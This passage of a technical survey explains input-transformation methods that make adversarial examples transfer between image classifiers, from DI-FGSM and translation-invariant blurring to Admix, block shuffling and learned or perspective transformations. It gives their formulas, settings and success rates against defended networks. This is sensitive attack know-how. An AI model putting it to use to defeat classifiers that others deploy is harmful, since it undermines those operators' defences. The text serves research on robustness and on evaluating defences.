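In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) started from the overfitting explanation. If an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network's parameters, a small change to the finished adversarial image might stop the perturbation from working while leaving the object easy to recognise.

Their defence enlarges each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of at most 330 by 330, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331. An image with side length $r$ can sit in $(331-r+1)^2$ positions within the padded image, which gives 12,528 patterns over the 32 possible sizes. The network needs no retraining, and an attacker cannot know which pattern the defender will draw.

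The group tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. The C&W attack, an iterative optimiser named after Carlini and Wagner that looks for a small perturbation, reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0%, and random resizing and padding brought it back to 96.9%. On unaltered images, the defence lowered the same network's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Enlarging C&W examples by a single pixel, from 330 to 331, raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%. FGSM examples survived the transformation much better. With a perturbation limit of 10, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Researchers had seen the same difference between the two kinds of attack when they transferred examples from one network to another, and a network behind a random resizing step behaves like a slightly different network.

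The group also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and builds each example against 21 fixed resizing and padding patterns at once. The accuracy of the defended Inception v3 then fell to 62.9% under the C&W attack and to 32.8% under FGSM. The group presented these figures as a sign that the defence held up, especially on an ensemble-trained network. The defence came second with such a network in the competition that Kurakin and colleagues organised. But the same figures show that an example built on many transformed images also works better on transformations the attacker did not use.

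The method soon failed as a defence against attackers with full access. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) cut the defended model's accuracy to 0% with a perturbation limit of about 8. They averaged the gradient over many random transformations, so the attack didn't depend on guessing which one the defender would use.

### The algorithm

Each iteration of DI-FGSM has four steps:

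1. With probability $p$, transform the current image $x_t$. Otherwise, use it as it is.
2. To transform it, draw a whole number from 299 to 329, resize the image to that many pixels on each side, and add zeros around it at random to make 330 by 330.
3. Compute the surrogate's loss on the result and trace the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the pixels of $x_t$.
4. Update $x_t$ as in I-FGSM and clip it.

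In symbols, with $T(x_t;p)$ for the outcome of the first two steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x_t;p),y))\,\}$$

If the randomly drawn size is 310, for example, there are 20 rows and 20 columns of zeros to distribute, so the image can sit in 21 × 21 = 441 positions. Over all sizes there are 11,439 patterns. A run of about 19 iterations with $p=0.5$ uses only nine or ten of them. The attack uses the transformation only to compute the gradient. The adversarial example has the original size, and the attacker gives it to the target model without any border.

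The version with momentum, M-DI-FGSM, adds the same gradient to the running total of MI-FGSM. Three settings then produce the whole family of attacks:

| Probability $p$ | Decay factor $\mu$ | Iterations | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one, of size $\epsilon$ | FGSM |
| 0 | 0 | several | I-FGSM |
| 0 | above 0 | several | MI-FGSM |
| above 0 | 0 | several | DI-FGSM |
| above 0 | above 0 | several | M-DI-FGSM |

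Xie and colleagues expected this to help for two reasons. First, it resembles data augmentation, which keeps networks from overfitting. Second, their own defence used such transformations to make adversarial examples harmless. This suggested that transformed images are harder to attack, so optimising adversarial examples on them should make the examples more robust. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding produced the examples that transferred best.

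Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) later checked part of this reasoning in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They built 1,000 adversarial examples on Inception v3 with each of several attacks, then rotated, scaled and shifted them and measured the surrogate's loss. With I-FGSM, the loss was highest on the untouched example and dropped steeply as the transformation grew. With diverse inputs and momentum, the peak was lower but the loss fell slowly. The attack therefore finds perturbations that survive small transformations, though they are somewhat weaker on the exact image. Xie and colleagues only hypothesized that this is also why the examples fool other networks. They argued that because networks have similar decision boundaries, an example that stays adversarial throughout a small region is more likely to fool another network.

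### How it differs from Expectation over Transformation

Random transformations inside an attack were not new in 2018. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which the attack on the resizing defence also used. EOT looks for an input $x'$ that receives a chosen label under a whole distribution of transformations $t$, so it maximises

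$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]$$

minus a penalty for visible change. The aim was to make adversarial objects that work in the physical world, where the angle, distance and lighting vary. The group's best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Xie and colleagues named three differences between DI-FGSM and EOT. DI-FGSM is meant to fool unseen models, while EOT is used against a model the attacker knows. DI-FGSM transforms images to reduce overfitting, not to make the attack robust to the transformations themselves, as EOT does. It also uses one random draw per step instead of taking an expectation over transformations.

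The first two differences are in purpose, but the third is a matter of degree. EOT cannot compute its expectation exactly either, so Athalye and colleagues drew new transformations at each step and, for 3D objects, averaged over batches of 40. DI-FGSM uses a single draw per step. With $p=1$, it is close to a one-sample EOT that uses the sign of the gradient and is evaluated on other networks. Many later transfer attacks returned to averaging several input copies per step, which complicates comparisons with DI-FGSM.

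### What it did for transfer

The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, a perturbation limit of 15, a step size of 1, $p=0.5$ and $\mu=1$. Xie and colleagues first built examples on one network, then on six networks at once with the seventh held out as the target. These are the success rates in percent on Inception v4 and on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, the hardest target:

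| Attack | Inception v3 as surrogate: Inception v4 | Inception v3 as surrogate: ensemble-trained network | Six surrogates: Inception v4 | Six surrogates: ensemble-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5 | 3.6 | not tested | not tested |
| I-FGSM | 14.8 | 1.5 | 36.4 | 8.8 |
| DI-FGSM | 35.5 | 2.8 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.6 | 4.7 | 65.9 | 15.8 |
| M-DI-FGSM | 63.9 | 7.0 | 80.6 | 39.4 |

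With a single surrogate, diverse inputs and momentum each raise I-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4 by a little over 20 percentage points. Together they raise it by 49, slightly more than the sum. If both corrected the same fault in I-FGSM, adding the second would have helped less. The result fits the view of Xie and colleagues that the two methods reduce overfitting in quite different ways, and it explains why later researchers nearly always combine them. However, the experiment limited only the largest pixel change, so it doesn't show how much of either gain came from larger perturbations overall.

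The choice of surrogate also affects whether DI-FGSM or MI-FGSM works better. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM on all three undefended targets, for example by 53.8% to 50.1% on Inception v3, but lost to it on all three defended ones. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, DI-FGSM did worse than plain FGSM on every defended network. With six surrogates, however, DI-FGSM fooled the held-out ensemble-trained network almost twice as often as MI-FGSM did. As in the tests by Dong and colleagues, the six included the other two ensemble-trained networks, which made the defended targets easier to fool.

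The transformation also helps attacks that aren't sign-based. When Xie and colleagues added it to the C&W attack, transfer from ResNet-152 to Inception v3 rose from 11.4% to 33.0% in a test on 1,000 images.

### How often to transform the image

Xie and colleagues varied $p$ from 0 to 1 in the experiment with six surrogates. As $p$ grew, success on the held-out network rose and success on the surrogates fell. With Inception v4 held out, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 increased DI-FGSM's success on it from 36.4% to 67.9% and lowered success on the surrogates from 96.9% to 89.6%. Small values of $p$ brought much of the gain while lowering success on the surrogates very little. At $p=1$ the surrogates never process the untransformed image, so the attack never directly checks whether the finished example fools them.

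Xie and colleagues therefore recommended $p=1$ against a network unlike any the attacker has, and a moderate value when some of the targets may also be among the surrogates. With only one surrogate, the transformations barely reduced success against the surrogate itself, and DI-FGSM at $p=0.5$ still fooled Inception v3 99.9% of the time.

Increasing the number of iterations from 15 to 31 raised DI-FGSM's success on both the surrogates and the held-out networks. Earlier tests had found that I-FGSM transfers worse the longer it runs, so this is some of the better evidence that random transformations reduce overfitting. M-DI-FGSM improved in the same way, except on adversarially trained targets, where extra iterations did not help.

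### The rebuilt competition

For a harder test, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the three best defences from the 2017 competition and added three of its official baselines. They attacked with the eight surrogates and other settings of the winning MI-FGSM entry, and chose $p=0.4$. The success rates, in percent:

| Target | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place: denoising network | 14.0 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
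| Second place: random resizing and padding | 35.6 | 58.4 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Third place: compression, rotation, shifting, zooming | 30.9 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Average of the three baselines | 97.9 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| Average of all six | 62.4 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 73.0 |

The headline result was a rise in the overall average from 66.4% to 73.0%. That average is an odd measure of transfer because all three baselines were also among the eight surrogates. Diverse inputs lowered success on these baselines, as expected from the sweep over $p$. On the three actual defences, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%, more than twice the overall gain.

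The largest gain, 24 points, was against the group's own defence, but the attacker already had both its underlying network and its input transformation. The third-place defence is a better test because it relies on different transformations, and the gain there was still 18 points. Against the denoising network, M-DI-FGSM gained only five points and did slightly worse than DI-FGSM without momentum.

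### Surrogates on which it backfires

Random resizing and padding became a near-default part of transfer attacks, usually on the assumption that more variety in the input always helps. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that it depends on how the surrogate was trained. They ran MI-FGSM for ten iterations at a limit of 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, once without the transformation and once with it at every step ($p=1$). One surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on PGD examples. The targets were four networks with ordinary training, including the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and a recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. The success rates, in percent:

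| Target | Ordinary surrogate, without | Ordinary surrogate, with | Adversarially trained surrogate, without | Adversarially trained surrogate, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

As $p$ increases, the average for the adversarially trained surrogate falls and the other average rises, bringing the two closer together. Their changes from $p=0$ diverge like the blades of opening scissors, hence the name. The adversarially trained surrogate is still the better one with the transformation on, but an attacker who leaves the transformation on with this surrogate loses about ten points. Someone who tests a defence this way loses the same amount and will therefore overrate the defence.

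Jiang and Chen's transformation shrinks the image to between 90% and 100% of its size and pads it back, whereas Xie and colleagues' original enlarged it. This difference doesn't seem to explain the reversal. In a wider test, a version that enlarges the image by up to a tenth, much like the original, lowered results with adversarially trained surrogates by 14.2 points on average, compared with 9.1 for the shrinking version.

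A little adversarial training of the source model turned the transformation's gain into a loss. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B 41.2% of the time, and the transformation raised that rate by 13.0 points. When the ResNet-50 had been trained against perturbations of at most 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, the rate was 88.4%, and the transformation lowered it by 5.5 points. The reduction was largest, at 12.5 points, for a training limit of 2 and shrank to 6.6 points at a limit of 8. With ViT-B as the target, the effect at training limits of 0.5 and 1 was too small to tell from zero, so the exact limit at which the transformation starts to hurt is uncertain.

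### The bias-variance account

Jiang and Chen attribute the reversal to how noisy a surrogate's gradients are. Suppose a gradient consists of a stable signal, which is useful against other networks, and random noise, which is not. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the signal's energy to the noise's energy, the squared alignment between the gradient and the signal is $\rho/(\rho+1)$.

Averaging gradients over transformed images cancels some of the noise, which reduces variance. But resizing blurs fine detail and turns the signal away from its original direction, which introduces bias. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle of that turn, and let $k$ be the factor by which transforming and averaging multiply the ratio of noise to signal. The squared alignment becomes $c^2\rho/(\rho+k)$, so it changes by a factor of

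$$\varphi(\rho) = c^2\,\frac{\rho+1}{\rho+k}$$

With the invented values $c=0.9$ and $k=0.1$, a surrogate with as much noise as signal ($\rho=1$) has $\varphi\approx1.47$, so the transformation helps. If the surrogate has 37 times as much signal as noise, $\varphi\approx0.83$ and the transformation hurts. The two effects balance at $\rho\approx3.7$. As the noise disappears, $\varphi$ approaches $c^2=0.81$ because averaging has nothing left to remove.

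The measured ratios were about 1 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 37 for the adversarially trained one. Averaging the gradient over 20 random transformations per image cut its variance for the ordinary network to about 6% of the variance of a single untransformed gradient. For the adversarially trained network, the variance rose to 138%, because the transformations added more variation than averaging removed. The displacement was almost the same for both, at 0.93 and 0.92 times the length of the original gradient. Across 15 surrogates, variance fell for all six ordinary ones and rose for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones.

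A further experiment tested resizing and shifting separately. On adversarially trained surrogates, resizing caused a loss of 9.7 points and shifting a loss of 2.3. An interpolation method that blurs less roughly halved the harm. Both results fit the idea that blurring causes most of the bias.

Jiang and Chen consider the reversal established on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, but they call the bias-variance account only a candidate explanation. Their caution is justified, because the formula assumes that the transformation acts on the gradient as a fixed linear operation, and on real networks the error of that assumption was larger than the gradient itself. When they used measured constants to predict whether the transformation would help seven new surrogates, they were right about two. The measurements also averaged 20 transformations, while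 the attack draws one per step. The ResNet-50 trained at a limit of 8 has very noisy gradients, so by this account it should have benefited, but it lost 6.6 points.

They had more success with a simple rule that compares the gradient at an image with the gradients at five slightly noisy copies, and switches the transformation off if the gradients point in nearly the same direction. With its threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted whether the transformation would help or hurt for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Over 27 cases on three datasets it was right 21 times, which is no better than checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained.

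The study does not show what happens when an attacker combines defended and undefended surrogates. Xie and colleagues had combined them in 2018 and found that diverse inputs raised transfer considerably, but their defended surrogates had been trained only on one-step adversarial examples.

The effect is also much weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, at $p=0.5$, four ordinary surrogates gained 2.1 to 3.9 points and two adversarially trained ones lost 3.6 and 4.3. This reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of images of the same size and which Jiang and Chen had chosen beforehand to test how widely the effect held. The changes for seven surrogates ranged from −0.1 to +1.5 points, and an adversarially trained one gained the most. Low resolution may be the reason, but the choice of targets may also explain the result. All the CIFAR-100 targets were adversarially trained,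 and on CIFAR-10 one surrogate lost 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 but gained 0.1 against an adversarially trained target.

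## Translation, scaling, mixing and learned transformations, 2019 to 2026

DI-FGSM computes its gradient on one randomly transformed image per step. Attacks designed after 2018 used many other transformations, and most averaged the gradients of several copies of the input at each step, which made them slower. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) introduced the first of these attacks in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They avoided the slowdown by using one gradient to approximate an average over more than 200 shifted copies. They wanted to fool defended models, which mostly resisted MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM examples built on one undefended surrogate.

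### Shifting the image by blurring the gradient

Dong and colleagues compared heatmaps of the image regions that different networks rely on. Undefended networks relied on similar regions, while defended networks relied on different ones. An ordinary attack fits its perturbation to one exact image and to the regions the surrogate relies on in it, and they thought this was why it rarely fools a defended model. A perturbation that also has to work on slightly shifted versions of the image should depend less on those regions.

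Let $T_{ij}(x)$ be the image shifted by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, each between $-k$ and $k$. With weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x),y)$$

Computed directly, this takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step, or 225 for $k=7$. Write $G(x)$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of each term is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same shift. The gradient of the whole sum is therefore

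$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(G(T_{ij}(x))\big)\;\approx\;\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(G(x)\big)\;=\;W * G(x)$$

The approximation is that the gradient stays nearly the same when the image moves by a few pixels, so $G(T_{ij}(x)) \approx G(x)$. The attack then needs only one gradient, which it shifts in every direction and averages. This is the same as convolving the gradient with a kernel $W$, a small grid of weights. Each entry becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which blurs the gradient. The translation-invariant attack, TI-FGSM, uses the sign of the blurred gradient where FGSM uses the sign of the original one. MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM can use the blurred gradient in the same way.

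Take a row of three pixels with gradient (4, −1, 4) and the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The blurred value in the centre is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)+\tfrac14\cdot 4 = 1.5$$

FGSM would lower the middle pixel and raise its neighbours. Blurring the gradient changes the middle value from negative to positive. If the gradient is zero beyond the ends of the row, the outer values become 1.75, so FGSM would raise all three pixels. On a full image, blurring the gradient produces visibly smoother perturbations.

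To justify their assumption, Dong and colleagues noted that convolutional networks recognise an object almost regardless of its position. They shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the average loss hardly changed. But if a shift never changed the loss of any image, the gradient would move with the image, and moving it back would restore the original gradient. All 225 terms would then be identical, and averaging them would cause no blur. The kernel matches the true average only if the gradient stays in place while the object moves.

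The blur may also work because it removes fine detail from the perturbation. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that adversarially trained models are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations, which vary from pixel to pixel, but remain vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

### The gains against defended models

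Dong and colleagues attacked eight defences: the three ensemble-trained networks, the three best defences from the 2017 competition and two that clean the image before classifying it. They used a perturbation limit of 16 and a 15 by 15 kernel with Gaussian weights, which fall off smoothly with distance. These are the average success rates over the eight defences, in percent:

| Attack | Inception v3 as surrogate, no blur | Inception v3 as surrogate, blur | Four surrogates, no blur | Four surrogates, blur |
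|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 29.5 | 45.6 | 72.8 |
| M-DI-FGSM | 19.7 | 41.1 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

With one surrogate, the blur doubled the success rates of all three attacks with almost no extra computation. The 82% in the last row is more impressive than earlier results against ensemble-trained networks because all four surrogates were undefended, while earlier attacks had included networks closely related to the target among their surrogates.

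M-DI-FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 in 37.4% of cases with a Gaussian kernel, but in only 25.6% with a kernel of equal weights. The success rate rose with kernel size up to about 15 by 15 and then levelled off.

FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 with or without the blur, so larger perturbations cannot explain its gain. The sign function may be part of the explanation, because it gives a tiny, noisy gradient entry as much influence as a large one, and blurring first would remove some of that noise. Attacks that limit the root-mean-square change instead normally follow the gradient itself. When Dong and colleagues set this limit to 10, blurring hardly helped the one-step attack built on four surrogates, raising its success rate from 20.9% to 21.8%. However, M-DI-FGSM still gained under the same limit, from 49.9% to 62.4%.

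TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient, is mainly useful against defended models. Tests on undefended models used a smaller 7 by 7 kernel, and the blur helped less. MI-FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 52.4% of the time with the blur and 47.1% without it. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the blur lowered M-DI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4 from 77.8% to 73.9%.

### Scaled copies and "model augmentation"

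Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, combined a new update rule, Nesterov's, with a new transformation. The transformation divides all pixel values by powers of two, and the attack maximises the average loss over the resulting copies:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J\big(x/2^i,\,y\big)$$

With $m=5$, a pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 in the five copies. The image keeps its size and layout but fades towards black if zero stands for black, or towards mid-grey if the network's pixel values run from −1 to 1. Each step needs five gradients, one for each copy.

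Lin and colleagues gave a general reason why such copies should help, and later attack designers adopted their terms. They call a transformation $T$ loss-preserving if $J(T(x),y)\approx J(x,y)$ for every image $x$. Feeding transformed images to a network $f$ is then equivalent to using a new network, $f'(x)=f(T(x))$, with about the same loss, which they call model augmentation. An attacker who averages over several loss-preserving transformations imitates an attack on several surrogates without training or finding them.

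To show that scaling qualifies, they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss of four networks. The average loss stayed nearly constant between 0.1 and 1.3. Their definition requires a similar loss for every image, which an average doesn't show. The faintest of the five copies also uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested. They did not know why networks tolerate scaling, but suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, might be the reason.

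The word "approximately" is essential to the definition. If a transformation preserved the loss exactly for every image, $J(T(x),y)$ and $J(x,y)$ would be the same function of $x$ and have the same gradient, so the augmented model would add nothing. A useful transformed copy therefore has to change the gradient while the surrogate still classifies it correctly, and these two requirements conflict.

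Scaling evidently changes the gradient enough to improve transfer. Examples built on Inception v3 with Nesterov updates alone fooled Inception v4 52.6% of the time, and adding scaled copies raised this to 76.0%. Against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, success rose from 6.4% to 17.4%. Lin and colleagues then combined their two methods with the blur and random resizing, using four undefended surrogates. The resulting examples fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for the blur and resizing without the two new methods.

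Scaling moves an image along a straight path towards one uniform colour. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) adds paths towards other colours. Three values for each of the red, green and blue channels give 27 candidate colours. The attacker ranks these by how well attacks using them transfer on a separate set of images, then uses the best few.

### Mixing, frequencies and shuffled blocks

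All these transformations alter a single image, while *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) also uses other images. Wang, He and colleagues started from mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels, and found that it worked poorly as an attack. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, plain mixup lowered success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and raised success on Inception v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2%. They attributed this to the second image, which can be weighted as heavily as the first, and to the blended label, which adds a gradient for the wrong category.

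Admix corrects both. It keeps the original label and adds only a small share of another image $x'$ from a different category before making the usual scaled copies:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{2^i}\,(x+\eta\,x'), \qquad \eta = 0.2$$

With three added images and five scales, each step averages 15 gradients, three times as many as the scale attack. In a test that varied the number of added images, success was lowest with none and rose up to three. The extra computation does not explain the whole improvement, because adding one image raised success while using the same five gradients as the scale attack. Wang and colleagues suggested that mixing moves the image closer to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the gradient is a better guide. They tested this by pasting in a patch of another image instead, which worked less well, but pasting differs from mixing in too many ways for the test to settle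 the question.

Long and colleagues moved the search to the frequency domain. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, each with its own coefficient. Their spectrum simulation attack adds random noise $\xi$ to the pixels, with a standard deviation of 16, and computes the transform $\mathcal{D}$ of the whole image. It then multiplies each coefficient by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 (together, the mask $M$) and converts the result back to pixels:

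$$T(x)=\mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

Each step averages 20 such copies. The method is based on the idea that networks use similar regions of an image but rely on different frequencies. Long and colleagues measured how strongly each network's loss responds to each frequency coefficient and found clear differences between networks. The surrogate's responses, averaged over the randomly altered copies, covered nearly all the frequencies to which the other networks were sensitive, while scaled or Admix copies covered fewer. When they applied the same noise and random factors directly to the pixels, average success with Inception v3 as the surrogate fell by 15.0 percentage points, which shows that the frequency step adds to the effect of random noise.

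Block shuffle and rotation changes the image locally. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, cut the image into a two-by-two grid of blocks, shuffle them, and rotate each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees, filling the gaps with zeros. Each step averages the gradient over 20 such copies. Different networks attend to different regions of the same adversarial example, and the method aims for a perturbation that works regardless of the region. Breaking up the object changes which regions the surrogate relies on, so averaging over shuffled copies resembles attacking several networks that rely on different regions. Shuffling and rotation each improved on MI-FGSM, and the combination did best.

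The table shows results from the papers that introduced these attacks, for adversarial examples built on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4. Each row compares the new attack with an earlier or simpler one from the same experiments. All the attacks use a perturbation limit of 16 and momentum or Nesterov updates.

| New attack | Gradients per step | Success, % | Compared with | Gradients per step | Success, % |
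|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred gradient | 1 | 52.4 | MI-FGSM | 1 | 47.1 |
| Scaled copies, Nesterov updates | 5 | 76.0 | Nesterov updates alone | 1 | 52.6 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6 | Scaled copies | 5 | 69.4 |
| Spectrum simulation | 20 | 88.2 | Scaled copies, Nesterov updates | 5 | 76.0 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 20 | 96.2 | Admix | 15 | 82.2 |

The success rate nearly doubled from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number of gradients per step also rose from 1 to 20. Only the first row compares attacks that use equal computation, so in the other rows the effect of the transformation can't be separated from the effect of using more copies. Long and colleagues also tested a gradient method that uses a similar amount of computation, sampling 20 neighbouring points per step, and it reached 75.0%.

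Defended models remained much harder to fool. In the block-shuffle experiments, block shuffling with Inception v3 as the surrogate fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 29.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for Admix. When the surrogate was the undefended Inception-ResNet v2, block shuffling only matched the path-augmented method, at 51.0%.

### Choosing combinations: Learning to Transform and OPS

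By 2023 attackers could choose from many transformations, and combining them was an obvious next step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that some combinations weaken the attack. In small tests with five operations, the best choice differed from image to image and from step to step. Even five operations over ten steps allow $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, sequences, so an attacker cannot try them all.

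Their attack, Learning to Transform, adjusts its choices as it runs. The pool contains ten kinds of transformation with ten settings each, and every operation has a probability. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw ten combinations of two operations each, according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply them to the current image, average the ten gradients and update the image as in MI-FGSM.
3. Measure the surrogate's loss on the updated image under the same combinations, and raise the probabilities of the operations that gave a high loss.

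The attack fooled nine other networks 89.0% of the time on average with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The average was 80.9% with one operation per copy, and going from two operations to five added only 2.3 points. The number of copies mattered more. Increasing it from 1 to 20 raised average success from 75.7% to 91.1%, and going to 50 added another 1.5 points, so Zhu and colleagues recommended 20. Scaling was the most valuable operation, and removing it from the pool lowered success by 23.5 points.

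They also found that learned choices beat random ones by at least 31 points for every surrogate they tried. But an attacker may not need to choose transformations so carefully, since an attack called OPS does without learning. According to the algorithm in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, which builds on OPS, each step draws $N_e$ small random perturbations and, for each of them, $N_p$ random operators such as image transformations. The attack computes a gradient for every pairing and one for the unchanged image, then averages all $N_e \times N_p + 1$ gradients. With ten perturbations and ten operators, each step would take 101 gradients.

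Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested OPS and Learning to Transform with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Averaged over eight networks, including the surrogate, OPS succeeded 93.2% of the time and Learning to Transform 90.9%. On the four transformer-based targets, the averages were about 87% and 82%. Random sampling can therefore match learned choices, at least with a good pool of operations and enough transformed copies. Liang and colleagues point out that both attacks require far more computation than attacks that use a single kind of transformation, and that both still depend on which operations their designers put in the pool.

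### What designers vary in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly keep existing update rules and change the geometry of the image copies. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) resizes parts of the image by different amounts, applies a further projection, and averages the loss over the resulting copies before an ordinary MI-FGSM update. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review lists attacks that warp the image, mask patches of it or mix its frequencies.

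Liang and colleagues simulate photographing the image from an angle. They move its four corners at random, by up to 30% of its height or width, and stretch the picture to fit. This perspective change has eight degrees of freedom, two coordinates for each corner. If an attack draws all four corners independently, simpler changes such as shifts almost never occur. Liang and colleagues calculated that the corners would form a parallelogram about once in 70,000 draws. They therefore draw all four corners independently in only 40% of the copies of the image. In the others they draw three, two or one and derive the rest, so that the result is a parallelogram, a rectangle or a shift.

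With 20 copies per step and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack averaged 82.9% over the same eight networks, compared with 77.1% for block shuffle and rotation. Another attack, which resizes the image to several scales and merges parts of it, averaged 82.2%. When Liang and colleagues drew each copy at random from one of these two methods, still using 20 in total, the average rose to 85.5%. More varied transformations therefore helped without additional copies, which most earlier comparisons had not shown.

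Long and colleagues explain their results in terms of frequencies, the inventors of block shuffling in terms of attention, and Liang and colleagues in terms of viewpoints. Each group uses a measurement suited to its own transformation. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) offers a more general account. When an attack averages the loss over random noise around the image, the gradient of that average can change only gradually as the image changes, and the paper proves an upper bound on the rate of change for Gaussian noise. The gradients of successive steps then agree more closely, and quirks of the surrogate confined to a tiny region around the image have less influence. Jiang and Chen similarly view averaging as a way to remove noise from the surrogate's gradients.

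The smoothing account would explain why so many unrelated transformations help, but not why some help much more than others. Liang and colleagues compared several transformations in attacks from ResNet-50 on ConViT, a network that combines convolutional and transformer features. MI-FGSM without any transformation succeeded 13.7% of the time. Elastic distortion, which pushes small areas of the image in different directions, raised this to 23.0%, while perspective changes raised it to 49.3%.

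### Diversity against recognisability

That comparison also shows that greater freedom to distort an image does not always help. Thin plate splines, which bend the image like a flexible sheet, have more degrees of freedom than a perspective change but reached only 37.5%. Affine changes, which have six degrees of freedom and keep parallel lines parallel, reached 41.3%. Liang and colleagues suspect that flexible warps disturb the object's structure and therefore the gradient's direction. The reason remains uncertain because they tested only one pair of networks here, and a more flexible warp may also be more severe.

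Earlier attacks had shown similar limits. In the block-shuffle experiments, success rose with the rotation angle up to 24 degrees and then fell. It also fell when the grid had more than three blocks on each side. Admix worked best against ensemble-trained networks when the added image had a weight of 0.2, and adding more than three images tended to reduce success against undefended targets. Every transformation seems to have a best strength, because weak transformations produce copies too similar to correct the surrogate's quirks and strong ones remove too much of the object.

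The best transformation strength is high enough to make the surrogate misclassify some images. Inception v3 classified only about 86.8% of block-shuffled images correctly, even before the attack had any effect. Wang and colleagues accepted these errors and relied on averaging over 20 copies to cancel the resulting noise. They attributed the poor results of finer grids to variation that averaging could no longer remove. An attacker who can use more copies may therefore be able to use stronger transformations, and a strength tuned for 20 copies may not suit 5 or 100.

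These attacks may add to the problem by averaging the raw gradients of all copies and normalising only the result. The size of a gradient depends on the surrogate's prediction error, so the least recognisable copies could dominate the average early in an attack.

Learning to Transform has a related weakness, because it favours operations that give a high loss. The loss can be high because the perturbation still works after the transformation, which is what the attacker wants, or because the transformation itself makes the object unrecognisable to the surrogate. An attacker cannot tell which from the loss on the adversarial image alone, but could check by applying the same transformation to the original image and comparing the losses. This would take an extra forward pass through the surrogate but no extra gradient computation.

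## The first attacks on intermediate features, 2015 to 2020

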